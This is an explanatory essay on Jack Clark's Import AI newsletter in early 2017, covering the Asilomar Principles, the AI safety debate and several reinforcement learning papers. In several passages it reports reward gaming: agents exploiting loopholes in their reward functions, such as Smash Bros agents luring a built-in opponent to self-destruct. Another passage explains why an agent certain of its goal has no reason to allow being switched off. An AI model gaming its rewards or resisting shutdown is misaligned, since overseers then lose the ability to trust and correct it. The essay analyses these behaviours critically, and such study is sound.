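# Import AI from January to March 2017: Jack Clark's newsletter on the Asilomar Principles, deep reinforcement learning and computing power

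## Jack Clark and his newsletter at the start of 2017

*Import AI* is a weekly newsletter on artificial intelligence research. Jack Clark, a British-born technology journalist, started it in 2016, at about the time he left journalism for the AI laboratory OpenAI, and he still writes it. Issues 23 to 35 came out in the first quarter of 2017. The quarter began just after a computer program had won a long run of games against strong human Go players. The Asilomar AI Principles, 23 principles for AI development that came out of a conference in California, were published during the quarter. Clark covered these events while working for OpenAI, one of the organisations in the news, which affects how far readers can rely on his coverage.

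Clark studied English literature and creative writing at the University of East Anglia, according to Lake (2026), in *British-born Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark is a multi-billionaire*. Clark then freelanced and worked for ZDNet, spent nineteen months covering data systems and cloud computing at The Register in San Francisco, and joined Bloomberg in August 2014, according to Roush (2016), in *Ex-Bloomberg reporter joins artificial intelligence company*. At Bloomberg, Clark first covered companies such as Oracle and Dell, and later Google and AI. A former Bloomberg colleague, writing in Entrepreneur, recalled trying to talk Clark out of leaving and said Clark regularly advised anyone who wanted better AI stories to "just read the research papers". Many of the longer items in *Import AI* start from a paper.

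In the fourth issue of *Import AI*, in August 2016, Clark (2016) told readers that he was joining OpenAI as strategy and communications director. He described the job as "explaining AI to the world" and promised to keep writing the newsletter "in my spare time". In its notice of the appointment, OpenAI listed his duties as community outreach, policy, communications and strategy.

OpenAI introduced itself in December 2015 as a non-profit research company that would develop AI to benefit humanity as a whole, without needing to make money (OpenAI, 2015). Sam Altman and Elon Musk were its co-chairs, and its donors had committed $1 billion, though it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of that over the next few years. At about the start of 2017, almost six years before ChatGPT was released, OpenAI had 45 people, according to its *Team update*.

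### The terms and the state of the field

Clark wrote for people who already knew some of the vocabulary, and the issues rarely stop to define it.

A neural network is a program made of layers of simple numerical units, each layer passing numbers to the next. Deep learning uses networks with many layers. Programmers show the network examples instead of writing its rules by hand, and a training procedure adjusts the strength of the connections between units until the outputs are correct. In issue 4, Clark compared this to plumbing in which liquid flows from the bottom of a stack of vessels to the top, then washes back down and alters a number at each vessel on the way. The downward flow represents the correction of errors, which is how the network learns.

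In reinforcement learning, a system called an agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever brings more reward over time. A rule called the reward function determines the reward. Training depends on that rule alone, not on what the designers meant by it, so an agent may get a high score in a way nobody wanted. In issue 24 of *Import AI*, Clark passed on a comparison of AI researchers to the people who write tax laws, and of AI systems to the multinational companies that look for ways around them.

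A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a pair of competing neural networks. One produces samples, such as pictures of faces, while the other learns to distinguish them from real data, and each improves by learning from its failures against the other. Issue 24 links to a tutorial on GANs by Ian Goodfellow, who had introduced the method with colleagues in 2014 and worked at OpenAI when the issue came out.

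Researchers compared reinforcement learning methods by running them on old video games for the Atari 2600 console. The agent receives the screen image and the score, and the same learning method has to handle dozens of different games. The score serves as the reward and lets separate laboratories compare results. By 2017 the test was becoming less useful. In issue 24 Clark congratulated Miles Brundage, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, on correctly predicting the past year's progress on Atari, and four issues later he asked readers what other tests the field could use.

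The main AI news at the time was about Go, a board game with far too many possible positions for a computer to search them all. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, had built AlphaGo, which combines neural networks with a search through likely moves and had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. In issue 24, of 9 January 2017, Clark reported that AlphaGo had spent a few days playing strong players online under the name "Master". He wrote that it had won all 60 games, adding that one was technically a draw because a connection had failed. His only complaint was that he would have preferred the name "Teacher". The next item looked ahead to a match between professional poker players and Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University.

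### What an issue contained

Each issue has one or two dozen short items, most of them a single paragraph headed by a jokey phrase. When an item runs longer, the next paragraph begins with a row of dots. This paragraph may add a second paper, a doubt or a pun. Clark often gives his own opinion there, since the first paragraph tends to stay close to the source.

Some items in Clark's *Import AI* consist only of figures. Issue 23 gives the number of robots in Amazon's warehouses, which rose from 1,000 in 2013 to 45,000 in 2016. Issue 24 lists prices for lidar, the laser sensor that many self-driving cars use to measure distances, from $89,112 for a 2007 model, adjusted for inflation, to $7,500 for the one that Google's sister company Waymo had designed for 2017. Clark warned that the sensors had "somewhat differing capabilities", so their prices are not strictly comparable.

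In issue 23 Clark sought readers' comments for a blog post that Brundage was writing on AI progress. In issue 28 he urged organisations to publish useful data of their own and offered to help by email. He had made such requests since the first weeks of *Import AI*, when he wished for a web service that would enlarge small photographs. A week later he reported that one existed. His corrections were just as informal. Issue 28, for example, supplies a link to a research paper that he had forgotten to include the week before. Issue 25 has an advertisement for a conference, labelled "Sponsored".

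A typical issue ends with two sections. "OpenAI bits and pieces" (the spelling varies) collects news about Clark's employer, and "Tech Tales" is a very short science fiction story. The arrangement was fairly new. Issues 4 and 5 have neither section, and issue 23 has a story but no OpenAI news.

### Issue 26, item by item

Issue 26 came out in the second half of January 2017. It has twelve main items, one entry of OpenAI news and a story.

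It opens with a complaint from Denny Britz of Google that AI researchers publish too little about their equipment and settings for others to repeat their experiments, so researchers find it easiest to build on their own earlier work. Britz wanted them to release their code along with their papers.

Clark next reported that Tesla cars with Autopilot software had a crash rate 40% lower than those without it, according to data that Tesla itself had given to the US road safety regulator. He put this under the words "Self-driving cars save lives", but the figure doesn't establish that, because Autopilot only assisted a driver who had to keep watching the road, and the figure measured crashes rather than deaths. He then turned to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who suspected that owners of truly autonomous cars would send them round the block while they bought a coffee.

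Two short items follow, one about a neural network that draws imitation Egyptian hieroglyphs and one about Facebook and others releasing PyTorch, a software framework for building neural networks. Much of the PyTorch item is quoted from the project's own description. PyTorch later became the standard tool of AI research, but a reader in January 2017 would have had no reason to think it more important than the hieroglyph project.

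A longer item covered a University of Toronto paper on the "effective receptive field" in image-recognition networks, the part of a picture that actually influences a given unit in the network. Clark called this optometry for computers. He reported "interesting parallels" with the visual systems of mammals and hoped for some theory in a subject that still relied largely on trial and error. He did not explain what the parallels were or what the paper found.

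Clark next covered automation. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, blamed a political system that fails to spread the benefits, not the technology. Clark then listed hourly costs for the same industrial work: 5 euros for a robot, 10 for a worker in China and 50 for a worker in Germany. He attributed the robot figure to Kuka, which makes industrial robots, but didn't mention the company's interest in the comparison.

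The talking agent in the issue's title appears after a paragraph on brain cells that help mice keep track of where they are. A group at Georgia Tech had trained a reinforcement learning agent to comment on its play in Frogger, an arcade game about a frog crossing a road. One of its lines is "Looking forward to a hopping spot to jump to catch my breath". Clark thought that commentary like this could help people diagnose what agents are doing, and imagined children's entertainment in which the characters shout out their goals. The commentary is useful for diagnosis only if it describes what actually drives the agent's moves, and the item includes no evidence that it does.

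Clark also reported that Klaus Schwab, the founder of the World Economic Forum, had told Google's co-founder Sergey Brin that a prime minister counted Google's parent company, Alphabet, among the world's three or four remaining powers. The US Food and Drug Administration had cleared a program from Arterys that marks out structures in heart scans, which Clark took as a sign of how fast AI moves from research to use. An Amazon promotional video about renewable energy reminded him of a Cory Doctorow story in which system administrators outlive an apocalypse.

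The only entry under OpenAI is an announcement that Tom Brown, a staff member, would speak at a San Francisco conference in March, with a code for 20% off the ticket. The issue ends with a story about a computer virus on a moonbase.

### Writing about an employer

Clark had a conflict of interest. OpenAI paid him to handle its communications, and every week he reported on OpenAI and the laboratories that competed with it for researchers and attention, mainly those of Google and Facebook. He also wrote, with two others, the *Team update* in which OpenAI introduced its new staff.

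Clark put news about his employer, OpenAI, under its own heading near the end of the newsletter. Much of it was promotion, such as a discount code in issue 26 and a job advertisement in issue 27, and the heading let readers treat it as such. But he also included OpenAI's work elsewhere. Among the main items of issue 28, he tried out a new citation-finding tool on an OpenAI paper and listed what it "recommended we consider citing", where "we" can only be OpenAI. The next item describes a tutorial inspired partly by the same paper. In issue 29, Clark mentioned OpenAI's software for managing clusters of computers in an item about the Chinese company Baidu. The web versions of issues 25 to 29 have no standing line telling new subscribers where he worked, though the job advertisement ("We're looking to hire") made it easy to guess.

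These are minor points, and the newsletter also covered competitors favourably. Clark greeted AlphaGo's winning run with "Champagne all round!", and one of the longest items in issue 27 is an admiring account of Google's work on very large neural networks. His selection of material is harder to judge. He worked among OpenAI's researchers, and their views on which problems mattered probably shaped what he chose to read. A separate heading could not correct for that influence, and no one can measure it from the issues alone.

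### Clark and *Import AI* since 2017

Clark stayed at OpenAI for more than four years. He still had his original title in April 2018, according to a biography published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2018), and later became policy director. In 2021 he co-founded Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main competitors. Anthropic announced in March 2026 that he would become its Head of Public Benefit and lead the Anthropic Institute, which studies and reports on the effects of powerful AI. He held that post in September, when Inskeep and Al-Waheidi (2026) interviewed him for *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'*. After the company listed on the stock market in November, Lake reported that Clark's fortune was estimated at $23.3 billion and that he had pledged to give away 80% of his Anthropic shares, though the prospectus allows him to revoke the pledge. The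 newsletter has more than 100,000 readers a week, according to the ITU's *Commissioner — Jack Clark*, and *Import AI 481* (Clark, 2026) appeared on 16 November 2026. Its items are longer now and usually include a paragraph headed "Why this matters", but issue 480 still ended with Tech Tales. Clark's conflict of interest has grown with his position. In *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) called himself both a narrator of what is happening in AI and an agent behind it, and wrote of trying to be clear about "my own culpability". The lead item of *Import AI 480* covers a mathematical proof that a start-up obtained with an unreleased Anthropic model, and Clark presents it as ordinary news.

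## The Asilomar Principles and the argument over AI safety

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from new technology, held a conference on AI at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, from 5 to 8 January 2017. Molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to agree limits on genetic engineering. More than 100 people attended the 2017 conference, including economists, lawyers and philosophers, according to the encyclopaedia entry *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI*. The speakers included both of OpenAI's co-chairs, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for warning about superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). The conference led to the Asilomar AI Principles, after the institute's previous AI conference, in Puerto Rico in 2015, had led to two open letters.

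### Drafting and voting

The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the organisers developed the principles. They read reports on the opportunities and dangers of AI, listed the views they found, and looked for overlap to condense the list into principles. Before the conference they surveyed the attendees and revised the list heavily in response. At Asilomar, small groups added principles, reworded others and in several cases left competing versions of the same one. The organisers then surveyed all the participants on every version, and the final 23 principles each had the support of at least 90% of them.

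The 90% threshold favours general wording, because objections from just over a tenth of attendees were enough to reject a proposal. It also measured agreement only among people the institute had invited, who may not have been typical of AI researchers.

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) has three parts. "Research Issues" (principles 1 to 5) covers the aims, funding and culture of research. "Ethics and Values" (6 to 18) covers topics including safety, privacy, shared prosperity and autonomous weapons. "Longer-term Issues" (19 to 23) covers AI much more advanced than any that existed in 2017.

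Under Principle 5, on race avoidance, teams developing AI systems "should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on ...". Under Principle 10, on value alignment, designers of "highly autonomous AI systems" should make sure that the systems' "goals and behaviors can be assured to align with human values" for as long as they run. Principle 19, on capability caution, is that "we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities", because experts disagree. Principle 22 is about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds a better version of itself, which builds a better one still. Under this principle, systems designed to improve or copy themselves in a way that could rapidly increase their "quality or quantity" must "be subject to strict safety and control measures".

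Most of the principles use "should", and only three, on personal data, catastrophic risks and self-improvement, use "must". The drafters didn't say who would check compliance or what would count as "strict" safety and control measures for self-improving AI.

Even people who signed the principles interpreted the one on capability caution differently. Dan Weld of the University of Washington agreed with it as a scientist but told the institute that it "bothers me", because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was close. He worried much more about lost jobs and about terrorists using AI. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville took it as a reason to assume that AI will become "maximally capable" and to prepare for that. A principle that both could accept can get 90% of a vote without resolving much disagreement.

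### What Clark told his readers

Clark attended the conference and covered it in three sentences under the OpenAI news in issue 28. He reported that "a bunch of people" had met at Asilomar, that many of them, himself included, came from OpenAI, and that they had "helped hash out" 23 principles, none of which he quoted. He wrote that the conference had taken place "earlier this month", but it was held in January and the issue came out on 6 February, so he may have written the paragraph in January. A week later, in issue 29, Clark gave the correct month in a one-line pointer to articles about the conference in Wired and on the blog Slate Star Codex.

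Clark described the principles as ones that "signatories shall attempt to abide by", which makes signing sound more binding than it was. The organisers wrote in the *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* that they hoped the principles would serve as "material for vigorous discussion and also aspirational goals". Anyone could add their name on the web page, which invites readers to show their support. A month later, the *FLI February, 2017 Newsletter* quoted Toby Walsh, an AI professor who had signed, calling the principles "just a start" and "a work in progress". Signers expressed approval of a direction without making a promise that anyone could hold them to. Clark did not say whether he had signed.

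His readers would have got a much better idea of the event from Scott Alexander's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017), on his blog Slate Star Codex. Most of the economists at Asilomar thought that machines were already putting people out of work, and many were optimistic about teaching the unemployed to program. Political scientists and lawyers discussed what would happen if two teams came close to superintelligence at the same time. If the prize for finishing first were large enough, both would probably skip the safety tests. The attendees, mostly Americans and Europeans, realised that they had few contacts among Chinese and Russian researchers. Alexander called most of the principles "generic platitudes", and reported that some people rolled their eyes at the exercise while other tables "did everything short of come to blows".

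Alexander also wrote that some researchers at the conference wanted a reinforcement learning agent that treats its reward as evidence about a goal it does not fully know, instead of simply maximising that reward. If a person moves to switch it off, such an agent has a reason to allow it, since the person may understand the goal better. An agent that is certain of its goal has no such reason, because it collects no reward once switched off. According to Alexander, the technical people thought this feasible, but only with a redesign of reinforcement learning from the ground up.

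Clark's brevity is partly excusable because, according to Slate Star Codex, the organisers discouraged attendees from reporting who had said what. But Alexander described the discussions under the same rule, and the principles themselves were public. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017) reported on 31 January that people were already signing them.

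Criticism was also public by then. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, had gone to the Puerto Rico conference but was not invited to Asilomar. Hibbard (2017), in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, dated 1 February, called the two principles on transparency "much too narrow". Under principle 7, people should be able to find out why an AI system caused harm. Under principle 8, a system involved in a court's decision should give an explanation that a competent human can audit. Hibbard argued that advanced AI might affect people in ways too subtle for them to notice, so nobody would know there was any harm to explain. He wanted the purpose and workings of every advanced system made public.

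Hibbard, who refused to sign, based his case partly on the vagueness of the other principles. People disagree about values, so someone must decide whose values an aligned system follows, and without transparency the public must trust "technology elites" to decide fairly. He anticipated the objection that openness would help criminals and hostile states build dangerous AI. He answered that data matters more than algorithms, and that governments could detect secret projects by their use of electricity, processors and bandwidth. The argument about detection is less convincing, because a government would also have to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary data centre, but his point about trust doesn't depend on it. Principle 4 does mention transparency, but only among "researchers and developers of AI", which leaves out the public.

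### Russell, Ng and LeCun

Clark gave far more space to AI safety in issue 29, in an item headed "AI needs its own disaster". It begins with Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook, who worried that the world would take safety research seriously only after a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. He said the arguments for ignoring the problem failed so plainly that they looked like "a defensive reaction". He compared AI researchers to the physicists who had denied that nuclear weapons were possible.

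The comparison shows that experts can be wrong about their own subject, but not that they are wrong in this case. Explaining why people hold a view also doesn't refute it. Russell repeated the charge years later in IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*. He also returned to Chernobyl in NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*, a report from a 2026 summit in New Delhi. He said that the head of an AI company had privately called such a disaster the best case, because governments would then regulate.

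Clark set two sceptics against Russell. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu, had described an "evil AI hype circle" in a lecture at Stanford's business school, in which exaggerated dangers attract money, the money pays for research against evil AI, and the results feed more hype. Ng called this "a massive misallocation of resources" and a distraction from the loss of jobs. In the transcript, *Artificial Intelligence is the New Electricity*, he named job displacement when asked what scared him about AI, and when the questioner turned to ethics, he said he was "just tempted not to talk about anything else". He wanted governments to pay unemployed people to study.

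Clark's version leaves out Ng's remark that research against evil AI is, "of course", a "positive thing". A reader of Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, copied out a longer excerpt that includes it. Ng objected to the amount of money involved. He also compared the worry to fear of overpopulation on Mars, saying that nobody has landed there yet, so nobody knows how to work on the problem productively.

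The other sceptic was Yann LeCun, the head of AI research at Facebook. Clark quoted him from mid-2016 as doubting that AI would threaten humanity's existence, with an ellipsis in the middle. City A.M.'s *Phew! Facebook’s AI chief says intelligent machines are not a threat* includes the missing words, which begin "I'm not saying that it's impossible". LeCun added that people would have to be very stupid to let it happen. The cut makes him sound more certain than he was and removes his reasons, which came later in the same answer. He argued that the wish to dominate is a human trait that machines would have only if people built it in, and that a second AI built to destroy a dangerous one would win if it had equal computing power.

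LeCun had taken part in the discussion at Asilomar a month earlier. The newsletter of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley mentions a "back-and-forth" between him and a panel on technical safety that included people from DeepMind and OpenAI. Clark may have relied on the older remark because of the rule about attribution. There were also sceptics outside industry. MIRI's newsletter quotes JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US Defense Department, calling claims of existential threats from AI "at best uninformed".

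Clark defended the research. He wrote that people react so emotionally to AI safety that they don't look at the work itself. He gave three examples of that work, which "all seem like reasonable avenues of research". He named no papers, but the sources are fairly easy to recognise.

The first was protecting machines from adversarial examples. These are inputs, such as photographs, with changes that are too small for a person to notice but make a neural network give a wrong answer, often with high confidence. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described them in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2013). A year later, Ian Goodfellow and two co-authors offered an explanation for them and a quick way to make them.

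Clark's next example, giving machines "effective intuitions through logical induction", must refer to *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI. The paper is about how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. It treats the probabilities as market prices and requires that no trader with a practical betting strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. Its algorithm provably meets this condition but is far too slow to use.

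Clark's example of robots that must not commit "acts of vandalism to achieve a tidy home" comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and five others. A robot rewarded only for cleaning quickly has no reason to go round a vase if knocking it over is faster. The paper mainly lists such problems and suggests experiments. By February 2017 three of its six authors worked at OpenAI, as did Goodfellow, so two of Clark's three examples came partly from colleagues.

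The examples partly answer the Mars comparison. Adversarial examples fooled systems that companies were already using, and researchers could test a cleaning robot in simulation. Logical induction is harder to defend on those grounds, since it had no bearing on any product of the time. But Clark's reply doesn't answer Ng's objection about money. Ng had granted that the research was worth doing, so showing that it is "reasonable" doesn't settle whether it was getting too much funding. That would take figures, and neither man offered any. The same issue reports that Ford would spend $1 billion over five years on one self-driving subsidiary, which could have been one side of a comparison, but Clark gave no figure for safety research.

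Clark told readers to "come to your own decision", but he referred them to a list of 200 readings from Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell directs, and to an internship run by that centre and MIRI. When Ng left Baidu, Clark wrote in issue 35 that Ng "occasionally plays down the emphasis people place on AI safety", a mild description of Ng's charge of massive misallocation.

### Tax lawyers and learning machines

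The tax law comparison in issue 24, which Clark had heard in conversation, is a better reply to LeCun than anything in issue 29. A company moves its profits to a tax haven because it owes its shareholders a return and the law has a gap, not because it bears the treasury ill will. Likewise, an agent can do damage without wanting to dominate if its reward function leaves something out. Anca Dragan, a Berkeley roboticist who signed the principles, told the Future of Life Institute much the same thing, saying that robots won't revolt but will "just try to optimize whatever we tell them to do".

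The comparison with tax loopholes is limited because tax lawyers know what the legislature intended, whereas a reinforcement learning agent of 2017 had only its score to go by. Legislatures can also close a loophole once they see it, but that works only while the damage is small enough to repair. Clark stretched the analogy when he added that AI systems may "break out of their pre-defined box". A company that uses a loophole stays within the law, and escaping control is a different and more serious failure. In experiments, agents had already exploited their rewards in small ways.

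By March, military research funding also covered AI safety. Issue 34 of *Import AI* reports that DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, was funding a programme called Lifelong Learning Machines, for AI systems that keep learning after they are put to use. Most systems at the time stopped learning before release, so their makers could test the version that would run, but a system that keeps learning can drift away from what was tested. DARPA therefore also wanted ways of monitoring such a system, of "setting limits on the scope of its ability to adapt", and of intervening when necessary. Clark called this "an AI safety component" without discussing it further. It was useful evidence against Ng's hype circle, because the agency asked for these controls as part of the engineering and didn't mention evil AI.

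### The principles after 2017

The list of signatures grew to 5,720, the total still shown on the Future of Life Institute's page. *CA ACR96*, a California Legislature resolution from the 2023–24 session that reproduces all 23 principles, lists 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 others. The institute describes itself as best known for the principles, but its demands have become stricter. Principle 23 would allow superintelligence if it served "widely shared ethical ideals" and all of humanity. In 2025 the institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

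Principles 5 and 22 describe what became the main dispute of 2026. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that each is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of AI development. In September, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei, by then head of Anthropic, agreed that development needed to slow. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thought the companies' competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. Two weeks later six companies, unlike the individuals who signed the Asilomar Principles, signed safety commitments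 at the White House, which Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, describe as voluntary.

No news coverage found from 2025 or 2026 assesses whether the Asilomar signatories kept to the principles. Such an assessment would be difficult because more than two thirds of the signers were not AI or robotics researchers, and the drafters never defined the corner-cutting that principle 5 was meant to prevent. The institute publishes an AI Safety Index, most recently in the summer of 2026, but it grades companies rather than the signatories.

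## Papers on reinforcement learning and GANs

Research papers took up far more space in *Import AI* than the Asilomar conference did. Clark covered several in every issue from 29 to 35, usually in a paragraph or two each. Four of the five papers discussed here are about agents that learn to act, mostly in games, and the fifth is about GANs.

### Learning against an opponent

In issue 29 Clark covered Gathering, a game made by DeepMind. He joked that DeepMind had copied it from his Sunday mornings, which he spent chasing a friend round an apple orchard, paralysing them with a laser beam and gathering the apples. He thought such research could be useful for large simulations with many agents. He wrote only "the less said about it the better" about a second game, Wolfpack. The item contains no results.

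The researchers were studying social dilemmas, in which each player gains by acting selfishly but everyone would do better if all cooperated. The textbook case is the prisoner's dilemma. In the version in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017), two players who cooperate get 3 points each, and two who defect get 1 each. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 4, and the cooperator gets nothing. Each player therefore scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, even though both score more if they cooperate than if they both defect. In DeepMind's games, the agents also had to learn how to cooperate or defect, whereas players of the textbook game only choose between the two.

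In Gathering, two agents on a grid earn a point for each apple, and apples grow back after a set time. An agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent for a while. Hits earn no points, so an agent's only reason to fire is to have the apples to itself. Leibo and colleagues varied how quickly the apples grew back and how long a hit agent stayed out, trained the agents for 40 million steps, and measured how often they fired. Agents fired a lot when apples were scarce or when a hit removed the other agent for a long time. They fired less when apples were plentiful. An agent gained nothing by removing the other if apples grew back faster than it could collect them alone.

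That much follows fairly directly from the rewards, but the effect of network size is more interesting. Agents with larger networks were more aggressive in Gathering, because hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples. In Wolfpack, two wolves hunt a prey, and a capture is worth more if both are close by. There, agents with larger networks cooperated more, because a joint hunt is harder to learn than a solitary one. When the researchers played trained agents against each other and tabulated the scores, both games produced prisoner's dilemmas, so the textbook analysis would treat them as the same. Gathering alone might suggest that more capable agents are more aggressive, but Wolfpack, which Clark's joke left out, is evidence against that.

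In *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Firoiu, Whitney and Tenenbaum (2017) trained agents to play a 2001 Nintendo fighting game in which players try to knock each other off a stage. An agent gained a point for each knockout, lost one each time it was knocked out, and received small rewards for damage. The researchers compared Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each action, with an actor-critic method, which directly adjusts the probabilities of actions, raising those that turn out better than a second network predicted. Within a day, agents trained with either method could beat the game's built-in opponent at its hardest setting.

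The Q-learners relied on a trick. The agent went to the edge of the stage and let the opponent begin a two-part attack. The first blow landed, a small loss for the agent, but the second missed and the opponent killed itself, which earned the agent a full knockout. This scored well under the reward function, but it worked only because the built-in opponent was predictable. According to Firoiu and colleagues, agents trained this way wouldn't have challenged even a low-level tournament player.

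The agent that faced professionals was an actor-critic that had trained for two weeks against old copies of itself. The researchers took it to two tournaments and listed its results against ten players ranked between 16th and 70th. It scored more knockouts than each of them, 65 to 36 in total. Some margins were narrow, such as 4 to 3 against the player ranked 50th, and everyone used the same character on the same stage. One player discovered that crouching at the edge made the agent stop attacking and eventually fall off the other side, a weakness much like the one the Q-learners had exploited.

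In issue 31 Clark reported that the agent could compete with top-ranked players and that the approach "works with both policy gradients and q-learning". (An actor-critic is a policy gradient method.) But Q-learning worked only against opponents that did not change, such as the built-in one, and did badly against agents that were still learning. Clark then quoted the description of the trick, and a reader could easily assume that the agent in the quotation was the one that beat the professionals.

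Clark's larger omission was the agent's reaction time. The agent responded in 33 milliseconds, while people need more than 200, and Firoiu and colleagues called this the main criticism of their work. When they delayed the agent's responses, it stayed fairly strong at two or four frames but got much worse at around six to ten. A follow-up paper, *At Human Speed* (2018), points out that the game pushes people to the limits of their reactions, a handicap the 2017 agent did not have. Clark presented the result as progress from simple two-dimensional games to complex three-dimensional ones, but the agent read the players' positions and speeds from the game's memory and never saw the screen.

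Clark suggested that Smash Bros. could become a stepping stone to StarCraft II, a war game that also has several players and hidden information. In 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar, which first learned by imitating human games, reached StarCraft II's top league and ranked above 99.8% of active players. Clark's item after Smash Bros. describes Stanford researchers who also used imitation, which he called "not particularly fashionable", to train a player for an older game in the series.

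### Rewards that come late

An agent in Smash Bros. gets some reward every few seconds. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game, the player has to get past lethal traps to reach a key before scoring anything. An agent that starts with random moves almost never reaches the key, so it has no reward to learn from.

*FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues, 2017) divides the agent into two networks, a Manager that sets goals and a Worker that chooses the moves. Both start from the same processed version of the screen, which the Manager turns into a list of numbers describing the current situation. The Manager's goal is a direction in which those numbers should change over the next ten steps.

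The Worker earns an extra reward for following the Manager's directions. At each step the program compares each of the last ten goals with how the situation has changed since the Manager set it. It calculates the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 1 if they match, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The extra reward is the average of the ten cosines, and the Worker learns from a weighted sum of this reward and the game score. The Manager learns from the game score alone. If the agent scores better than expected after moving in some direction, training shifts the Manager's goals towards that direction.

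The division helps because the Worker gets feedback long before the agent reaches the first key. On Montezuma's Revenge, the FeUdal agent solved the first room, worth 400 points, in fewer than 200 million training steps. An ordinary network with a memory took more than 300 million and then stayed at that score until about 900 million. The FeUdal agent went on to other rooms and scored up to 2,600. Two of its learned goals corresponded to a ladder and the key, which earlier researchers had picked out by hand. Vezhnevets and colleagues plotted the average of the best five agents from a large search over settings, so a typical run would probably have done worse.

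Clark correctly reported the score of 2,600 in issue 33 and compared it with his own scores, which ranged from about 600 to 3,200 "depending on how good my reactions were". This is only one amateur's range, but the comparison is more informative than the score alone because it puts the agent roughly at the level of a casual human player.

He also called the scores "record-setting" and "a vast improvement over previous approaches", which was wrong. Nine months earlier, *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) had reported a run in which its agent consistently scored 6,600. The method rewarded the agent for seeing unfamiliar screens. The bonus was 0.05 divided by the square root of (N + 0.01), where N is an estimate of how often the agent has seen something similar. A completely new screen gave a bonus of 0.5, and one seen a hundred times gave 0.005. Like the FeUdal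 agent's score, 6,600 is a best case, but it is two and a half times as high. Vezhnevets and colleagues claimed no record. They credited the earlier work with having "significantly advanced the state-of-the-art" on this game and suggested combining the two methods.

About nine months before issue 33, someone told Clark over coffee that AI would solve Montezuma's Revenge within a year. It took somewhat longer. In 2019, researchers at Uber reported that their method, Go-Explore, averaged more than 43,000 points. *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) still used the game to test new exploration bonuses.

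OpenAI's paper on evolution strategies avoids the question of which move earned a late reward. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, changed the network's parameters at random, let each altered network play a whole game, and looked only at the final scores. They then moved the parameters towards the changes that had done well:

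θ′ = θ + (α / nσ) × (F₁ε₁ + F₂ε₂ + … + Fₙεₙ)

θ stands for the current parameters and θ′ for the new ones. Each ε is a set of random numbers, one for every parameter. σ is the size of the changes, F is the altered network's score, n is the number of networks tried, and α controls how far the parameters move.

For example, suppose a network has a single parameter, θ = 1, with σ = 0.1 and α = 0.001, and the two random numbers are +1 and −1. (The researchers always tested changes in such opposite pairs.) The altered networks have parameters of 1.1 and 0.9. If they score 12 and 8, the sum is 12 × 1 + 8 × (−1) = 4. Dividing by nσ, which is 2 × 0.1 = 0.2, gives 20, and multiplying by α gives 0.02. The new parameter is 1.02, a small step towards the network that scored better. In practice, the researchers replaced raw scores with ranks so that one extreme score could not dominate the update.

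The method suits large numbers of processors because they need to exchange very little data. Computers produce "random" numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed always yields the same numbers. Each processor has all the others' seeds, so it can compute which changes they tried. The processors need to exchange only the scores, one number per game. In ordinary reinforcement learning, parallel processors have to send each other a correction for every parameter in the network.

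Salimans and colleagues trained a simulated human figure to walk in about 11 hours on one machine with 18 processor cores, and in 10 minutes on 1,440 cores. On 51 Atari games, an hour of training on 720 processors beat a day of training with a leading reinforcement learning method in 23 games and lost in 28.

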